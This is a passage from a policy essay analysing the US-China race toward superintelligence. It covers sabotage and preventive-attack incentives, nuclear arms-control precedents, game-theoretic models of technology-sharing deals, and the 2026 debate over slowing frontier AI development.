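Both could be right, because the critics mostly ask whether sabotage can end a project, while the defenders need only show that it can delay one. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months, the two sides are level. But if the leader sabotages its rival in return and delays it by six months as well, the leader regains its lead. In the role-playing exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development on both sides but never halted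 it, though this is a small sample of games. Even a slower race could be useful if safety research continued at its old speed.

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that nuclear weapons could deter the sabotage itself. America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might rather risk American superintelligence, which may never arrive or may not be decisive, than risk a nuclear war now.

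Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments will come to see a bid for superintelligence as a grave provocation, or even as an act of war. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also object that Rehman and colleagues confuse self-defence with aggression when they call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". However, the leader may say that its own project is a defence against the rival's. If each government believes its own project is defensive, each will see its own sabotage as self-defence and the other's as an attack.

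The escalation ladder is a better answer, because a government can carry out a minor covert attack without committing itself to a war, and cyberattacks between rivals are already common. But the mildest attacks are also the easiest to recover from. An attack strong enough to stop a determined leader would probably have to be physical, and physical attacks carry the greatest risk of nuclear war.

### Racing through the dangerous period

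A leader that expects sabotage might hurry instead of slowing down. If it reached superintelligence before its rival attacked, it might be able to block any later attack. Mazarr describes this as a kind of veto over the rival's strategy.

Rehman and colleagues also questioned whether a leader would gain anything by giving in to a threat of sabotage. Complying would mean giving up the same programme that a rival might destroy if the leader kept racing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leader would have to give up only the most dangerous kind of research. A government that avoided an intelligence recursion could keep its other AI projects, so it would still have something to lose.

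This answer is convincing only if the forbidden activity is narrow. But a narrow ban is hard to monitor, because a data centre running a recursion may look much like one serving customers. MIRI's wider ban on large concentrations of computing power would be easier to monitor, but a country that obeyed it would lose most of what it would lose to sabotage. MAIM needs a ban that outsiders can check and that a government can obey without giving up too much, and so far nobody has described one that clearly meets both conditions.

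Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They argue that the racing country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would show its intentions. But a country also has good reasons to protect its data centres from thieves, terrorists and ordinary spies. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A laboratory that Chinese intelligence can easily enter may be open to criminals too.

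Mazarr's 2026 essay proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", under which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence about AI, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, disperse and defend its data centres, and prepare its infrastructure and population for attacks that used AI. The proposal has a lot in common with Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, which also relies on resilience.

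The two approaches assume different kinds of progress. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no country will face a single moment of defeat. In that case, a policy of sabotage would add danger for very little benefit. But if one country suddenly pulled far ahead, its promise not to attack would do little to reassure a rival that could no longer enforce it. Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold could change his conclusions.

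### Which laggard has most reason to attack?

Governments may attack a rival's AI project without having adopted MAIM or any other doctrine. A preventive attack is one a state makes because it expects to be in a worse position later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine whether a state might go to war to deny a rival the advantages of advanced AI or to secure them for itself. The leader could therefore attack, but the laggard has the stronger motive if it expects to lose permanently.

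An invented example shows how the gap affects the laggard's choice. Suppose the laggard counts domination by the leader as a loss of 80 and nuclear war as a loss of 100. Sabotage has a 10 percent chance of leading to that war, an average loss of 10. Sabotage also prevents an average loss of 80 multiplied by the chance that the leader would otherwise achieve dominance and by the chance that the sabotage stops it. The laggard gains by attacking if the loss prevented is above 10.

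| The gap | Chance the leader achieves dominance | Chance sabotage stops it | Average loss prevented | Worth attacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and steady | 10% | 50% | 4 | No |
| Small but about to widen | 50% | 50% | 20 | Yes |
| Wide, with the leader's project exposed | 80% | 50% | 32 | Yes |
| Wide, with the project well protected | 90% | 10% | 7 | No |

A laggard that waits until it is sure of defeat may no longer be able to prevent it. The gap is therefore most dangerous when the laggard cannot close it but can still easily damage the leader's project. If the leader starts to fortify its data centres at that point, the laggard has to attack before the work is finished or lose its chance. Fortifying them while the gap is small is much safer, because the laggard then has little reason to attack.

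China is closest to the first row as long as it expects to stay a few months behind. It can hope to match each American model soon after release or, failing that, steal it. An intelligence recursion could quickly move China to the second row, even if the gap in months stayed the same. Russia is nearer the third row. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack. Russia also has few advanced AI projects to lose if the leader responds in kind.

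The leader could try to make defeat less frightening to its rivals. Delaney considers whether the United States could give its AI systems a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments or helping to build new systems without the same rule. A rival would have to be able to check this, and Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as the capability gap itself, since even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike can lead to war. For now, Chinese experts mostly seem to see AI as a long competition in which spreading the technology through the economy matters as much as having the best model, according to Mazarr. In the newsletter Import AI's reading of Burdette and Demelash's research, telling officials how powerful AI may become could help them prepare for it, but it could also persuade them that a preventive attack is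 necessary.

### What threatened states did in the nuclear age

States have launched several preventive attacks on nuclear programmes, but they chose targets that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, about fifteen years after Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at one of them. These attacks often delayed nuclear programmes without ending them. After the 1981 attack, Iraq began a secret uranium enrichment programme that was harder to find than the reactor.

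States were more careful with stronger opponents. President Kennedy's administration considered an attack on China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, but Moscow was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested a bomb the next month. In 1969, after Soviet-Chinese border clashes, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked Chinese nuclear sites. By then China had a small arsenal, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

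The United States also held back from preventive war during its nuclear monopoly. In all these cases, though, the country considering an attack was stronger and feared that a weaker rival would catch up. A laggard that attacked an American AI project would be trying to stop a stronger, nuclear-armed country from getting further ahead.

The closest parallel is the Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in March 1983. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it an attempt to disarm his country. Soviet leaders campaigned against the shield, tried to restrict it through arms control and studied cheap ways to defeat it, but they did not attack the American laboratories working on it. Russia and China have responded to later American missile defences in much the same way.

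This record suggests China would be more likely to spy, steal models and carry out deniable sabotage than to bomb an American data centre. But the Soviet Union could wait in 1983, because a working missile shield was many years away and thousands of Soviet warheads could still reach the United States. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent within months could not wait that long, and no nuclear power has been in that position.

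## Would sharing AI technology with a rival make the race safer?

An AI leader that worries about sabotage could try to make its lead less frightening by sharing some of its technology. The United States twice offered to share nuclear-age technology with the Soviet Union, which refused both times.

### Two American offers

In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, President Truman's representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would inspect all countries for secret atomic work, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs, destroy the ones it had and hand over its knowledge, but only once the system was working.

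The order of these steps was a serious problem for Moscow, because the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb project at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse, a ban on nuclear weapons first and controls afterwards. Whatever Baruch intended, his plan looked to Moscow like a way to prolong the American monopoly. Hatz describes a study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe that also attributes the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. A fairer plan might have failed too, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb.

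Soon after proposing his missile shield in 1983, President Reagan suggested that the United States could share it with the Soviet Union. He repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously, because the United States would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery. The two had nearly agreed on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed when Reagan refused to confine work on the shield to the laboratory.

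Reagan seems to have been sincere about sharing the missile shield. But it would not have been finished until long after he left office, and the Soviet Union could not have made a later president keep his promise. Once the shield worked, the United States would have had much less to fear from breaking the promise.

### Do rivals have to be equal before they can agree?

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that this took so long because Soviet leaders did not feel ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. If rivals must be equal before they can agree, the side that is ahead in AI may have to let its rival catch up to get an agreement. But the two superpowers reached some nuclear agreements much earlier, before their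 forces were equal.

| Proposal | Balance at the time | What the weaker side had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | Accept inspection and abandon its bomb project | Soviet Union refused |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States far ahead | Stop all nuclear tests except underground ones | Soviet Union accepted |
| Freeze on long-range weapons, 1964 | United States far ahead | Stop building while it was behind | Soviet Union refused |
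| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five countries with the bomb, the rest without | Give up the bomb in return for civilian nuclear technology | Most countries eventually accepted |
| SALT I, 1972 | Rough parity | Stop adding missile launchers | Soviet Union accepted |

The Soviet Union refused the two proposals that would have locked in its inferiority to the United States. It accepted the test ban because both countries were worried about radioactive fallout and because it could keep improving its weapons through underground tests. The countries that renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were even further behind, but they got something in return. Equality therefore seems to matter most when an agreement limits the forces that rivals compare.

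Even there, more than parity had changed by 1972. Spy satellites could now count missile launchers, so the Soviet Union could accept limits without admitting foreign inspectors, whom it had always suspected of spying. The two explanations are hard to separate because parity and good satellites arrived within a few years of each other.

Ferguson thinks China should negotiate over AI now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. The nuclear record gives little support for this. The Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable in 1946 and 1964, and it chose to keep building. China has declined to join American and Russian nuclear arms control while its arsenal is much smaller. Ferguson's proposal is more likely to succeed if it addresses a danger that both countries fear, as the test ban did, than if it limits how good Chinese AI can be.

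### A deal the laggard can enforce

The Soviet Union could not have enforced Reagan's promise. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), uses a mathematical model to look for a sharing deal that needs no outside enforcement.

In the model, two states build up ordinary AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Any discovery may produce "transformative AI", which ends the race with a permanent reward for the winner and permanent harm to the loser. Research costs money and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states.

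Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends permanently and both states go back to racing.

Both states can gain from the deal. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets useful technology without having to develop it. Accidents also become less frequent, because only the leader experiments and it shares only what it has already tested. In one of the paper's examples, each state expects to lose 0.5 per period to accidents when they race, but 0.25 under the deal.

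Paying the laggard to stop often does not work. Suppose the leader pays and moves one discovery further ahead each year. Once the laggard is five discoveries behind, it has no real chance of winning, so the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and resumes racing when it is four behind, while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this, so it has no reason to pay when the gap is three. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the deal never starts. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

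Sharing technology avoids this problem because the laggard never falls further behind, so it can always threaten to resume the race. That threat gives the leader a reason to keep the agreement.

Payment works in some versions of the model, and in a few it works when sharing does not. If discoveries are rare, the payments last long enough for the laggard to accept them. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works better than payment when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far away. Discoveries are coming quickly in 2026, but many developers no longer think transformative AI is far away. If it is close, the laggard would receive little before the deal ended.

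### Why the gap must be neither too small nor too large

An invented example shows how the size of the gap affects the bargain. Suppose winning the race rather than losing it is worth 100 to each side. The deal gives the laggard technology and savings worth 30. The leader loses 20 because it no longer has its older discoveries to itself.

| Discoveries the laggard is behind | Its chance of winning a race | Value of that chance | Result |
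|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 | The laggard refuses, because 40 is more than 30 |
| 2 | 25% | 25 | Both accept |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | The leader refuses, because 10 is less than 20 |

A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win than accept a deal to share technology, while one that is far behind would accept, but the leader isn't worried enough to offer. Stafford and Trager's example follows this pattern. A deal is possible when the gap is two discoveries, but not when it is one, or three or more.

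Surprisingly, a smaller prize can make agreement harder. If winning were worth only 40, the laggard's chances in the table would be worth 16, 10 and 4. The laggard would accept the deal at any of these gaps, but the leader would always refuse because it would lose 20 by sharing.

Whether the middle gap is best depends on how much ordinary AI is worth. If it is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any deal. If it is worth a great deal, the leader will not share it, whatever the size of the gap, and the laggard will not stop developing its own. The high-value case may be the closest to the present, because AI companies already earn large revenues from models that fall well short of transformative AI.

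The deal in the model requires less trust than the Baruch Plan did. Stafford and Trager tested one version in which the laggard could do research in secret and another in which the leader could hide its discoveries. A deal was still possible in both, but under fewer conditions. A leader with hidden discoveries, for instance, can promise to hand over one piece of technology at fixed intervals. But a leader that has had bad luck in its research may have nothing left to share, and the laggard will think it is cheating.

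### The nuclear precedent for sharing

Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and several could have built one within a decade. The superpowers then also promised to help them with civilian nuclear technology. Today about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

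Stafford and Trager argue that the superpowers made concessions because some countries were close to a bomb, and that most countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they were not too close. India, which refused to sign and tested a device in 1974, fits this pattern fairly well. But many of the most capable signatories, including West Germany and Japan, were also under American protection, and they might have agreed not to build a bomb even without help with reactors.

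India's test also shows how sharing can go wrong. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue the bomb, though one of those studies also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

This problem would be worse for AI. Nuclear power stations and bombs are different machines, and inspectors can monitor the enrichment plants that could supply both. With AI, the same chips, algorithms and researchers that improve a coding assistant can also help to build superintelligence. A laggard given the leader's older methods would learn much about how to build the technology it had promised not to pursue.

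The model also leaves out two important risks. In the model, the laggard cannot attack, even though it has agreed to let its rival win a race that permanently harms the loser. Transformative AI also always benefits the winner, which rules out loss of control. A sharing deal could make the race slower and more careful, but the leader would still have to make its final system safe.

### What could a leader share?

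"Sharing AI" could mean anything from publishing a safety test to handing over a complete model. These would have very different effects on the capability gap, the danger of a deliberate attack and the danger of a disaster that harms both sides.

| What the leader shares | Effect on the gap | Danger of an attack | Danger of a shared disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Small, unless they also improve the models | Little change | Falls if the rival uses them |
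| Access to models | Small, unless the rival trains on their answers | Falls a little while access lasts | Falls only if the rival does less research of its own |
| Economic benefits | Almost none | Falls if the rival trusts the promise | Falls, because losing matters less |
| Computing power | Narrows over time | Probably falls | Probably rises |
| Model weights | Closes at once, but may reopen | Uncertain | Rises |

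Sharing is easiest to defend when it involves safety methods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share any method it finds for preventing that. The paper cites a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

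Even this kind of sharing has limits. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapon designs. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's finding that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies took close cooperation and a lot of trust. Some AI safety methods also make models more useful. Training models on human judgements of their answers began partly as safety research and helped make chatbots a commercial success.

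Stafford and Trager mention another way to compensate a laggard, which is to give it access to a model through the developer's service without revealing how the model works. This has the same weakness as payment, because the leader can switch off the service once the laggard has fallen too far behind to race. China would also be unwise to run its ministries or armed forces on an American company's computers.

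Sharing economic benefits reduces what the laggard loses by coming second. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, a laggard facing a wide gap gained from sabotage, which prevented an average loss of 32 but added an average loss of 10 by raising the risk of war. If a believable promise of shared wealth and security cut the loss from being dominated from 80 to 20, sabotage would prevent an average loss of only 8, less than the 10 it adds. The same promise would also lower enmity, and in the older race models lower enmity makes both sides more careful.

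The promise is hard to make believable because nobody could force a country with superintelligence to keep it. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that member countries regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and together restrict the supply of chips to countries that stay outside. Members would start receiving benefits early, as in Stafford and Trager's deal, so they would not have to rely entirely on a promise about the distant future. But money would do little to reassure a government that mainly fears being overthrown by its rival.

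Selling chips to the laggard lets it run more copies of its models and train better ones. The leader can stop future sales, but it can't recall the chips it has already delivered. Renting out computing power from data centres abroad is easier to reverse. Both speed up the laggard's research without teaching the laggard anything new about safety.

Refusing to sell chips has dangers too. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and Ferguson thinks the American lead in AI gives China a reason to seize control of the island's chip factories soon. He suggests that China might not need to invade and could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. His scenario is speculative, but the more China needs chips it cannot buy, the more it would gain from controlling the factories.

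Handing over model weights, the most drastic kind of sharing, would close the gap in a day, but the gap would reopen if the leader had more chips and built the next model first. As with stolen weights, the laggard would gain a powerful model it didn't understand, and thieves would have another place to steal the model from. Equal models also might not prevent an attack. If each country's model could disable the other's power grid and communications, and striking first would also cripple the other's ability to respond, each would have a reason to strike first, like the rivals with 100 exposed missiles each.

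The kinds of sharing that narrow the gap most are also the most likely to make a disaster worse. Sharing safety methods and economic benefits looks much better, because it addresses the dangers without requiring the rivals to be equally capable.

### The case for keeping or widening the lead

The Trump administration wants the United States to stay ahead. Its legislative framework of March 2026 refers to a national strategy of "global AI dominance", and Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium that September because the country would lose its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to answer for what they create, but also thought it important to stay ahead.

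The administration's policy on chips has been less consistent. It has repeatedly loosened export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government trying only to maximise its lead would not do this, but the administration also has to consider chip companies' sales.

In May 2026 Anthropic urged Washington to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by tightening limits on Chinese access to chips and stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' answers. It calculated that tighter restrictions could leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. A 12-24 month lead is well above the present gap between released models, so Anthropic wanted the lead to grow.

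Some supporters of a large lead, including Aschenbrenner, want it partly so that the leader can slow down without losing the lead. Even if the leader did slow down, trying to widen the gap could be dangerous, because a laggard that expects the gap to grow has more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

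Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a game between two countries. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. They reject this model because it leaves out the catastrophic risks of racing.

Adding such risks can change the answer. Suppose the expected harm from disasters lowers each country's payoff by 2 if one country races alone and by 3 if both race. If its rival holds back, a country now gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −1 by racing and −2 by holding back. Each country should then race only if it expects the other to, so reassurance becomes valuable. The sizes of these reductions are invented, and someone who thinks disaster unlikely would choose smaller ones and keep racing.

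### The case for narrowing or pooling it

Few people who favour cooperation want to give China the best American models. Most of their proposals involve sharing safety research, placing limits on both countries or putting the most dangerous work under joint control.

Ferguson wants a détente based on AI arms control. Under his plan, the United States and China would use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop other countries from getting models with strong hacking abilities, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb. American companies would also agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. This would restrain the race but might not close the gap between the two countries.

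In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, argues that neither country can be confident of winning, because neither knows what the next models will do or what its rival has already stolen. He recommends starting small, with joint work on verification, safety standards and defensive uses of AI, which would be useful even if relations got worse. This is sensible, but it would do little to slow a race that was already close to its end.

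Other writers have revived the idea behind the Baruch Plan and propose concentrating the most advanced AI research in a single international project, so that no country could use it alone to dominate the others. Pooling would remove the gap where it is most dangerous and could reduce the pressure to rush. But members would have to agree on who controls the system, and each would need to know that the others were not running secret projects at home. A single project would also leave no competitor to limit the power of whoever took it over.

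### The campaign for pacing

A campaign to slow AI down without giving up the American lead falls between these positions. It began with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that automated AI research could produce results faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

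On 12 September Dario Amodei went further, arguing that leading labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in *GT Economic Investigates*, 2026, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*). Elon Musk agreed within hours, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would take similar steps. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies' profits.

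Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, saw a contradiction in Amodei accepting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while also wanting to hold China back.

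Publicly, the Chinese government gives access to AI priority over slowing it down. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The government also acknowledges dangers. Ferguson quotes Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who has called for more work on preventing "potential risks from frontier technologies".

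Some of the government's advisers are blunter. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report of a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, where Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He also said that rules should make AI trustworthy without holding it back. His remarks suggest that the campaign has not persuaded the people Beijing listens to, though he was not announcing government policy.

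Amodei's combination of pacing and export controls also differs from pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the laggard accepts restraint only once it has caught up. Export controls are meant to keep China from catching up, so it would have to slow down while still behind, which the Soviet Union refused to do in 1964.

Supporters of the controls can reply that without them, a Chinese company would overtake any American company that slowed down. That is a good reason for the leading country to keep some controls until it can check what its rival is doing. But if the controls stay in place after China has agreed to inspections and limits, Beijing will have good reason to see pacing as another Baruch Plan. A more promising offer would set out in advance which controls Washington would lift as China met each condition, so that neither government had to make all its concessions first.
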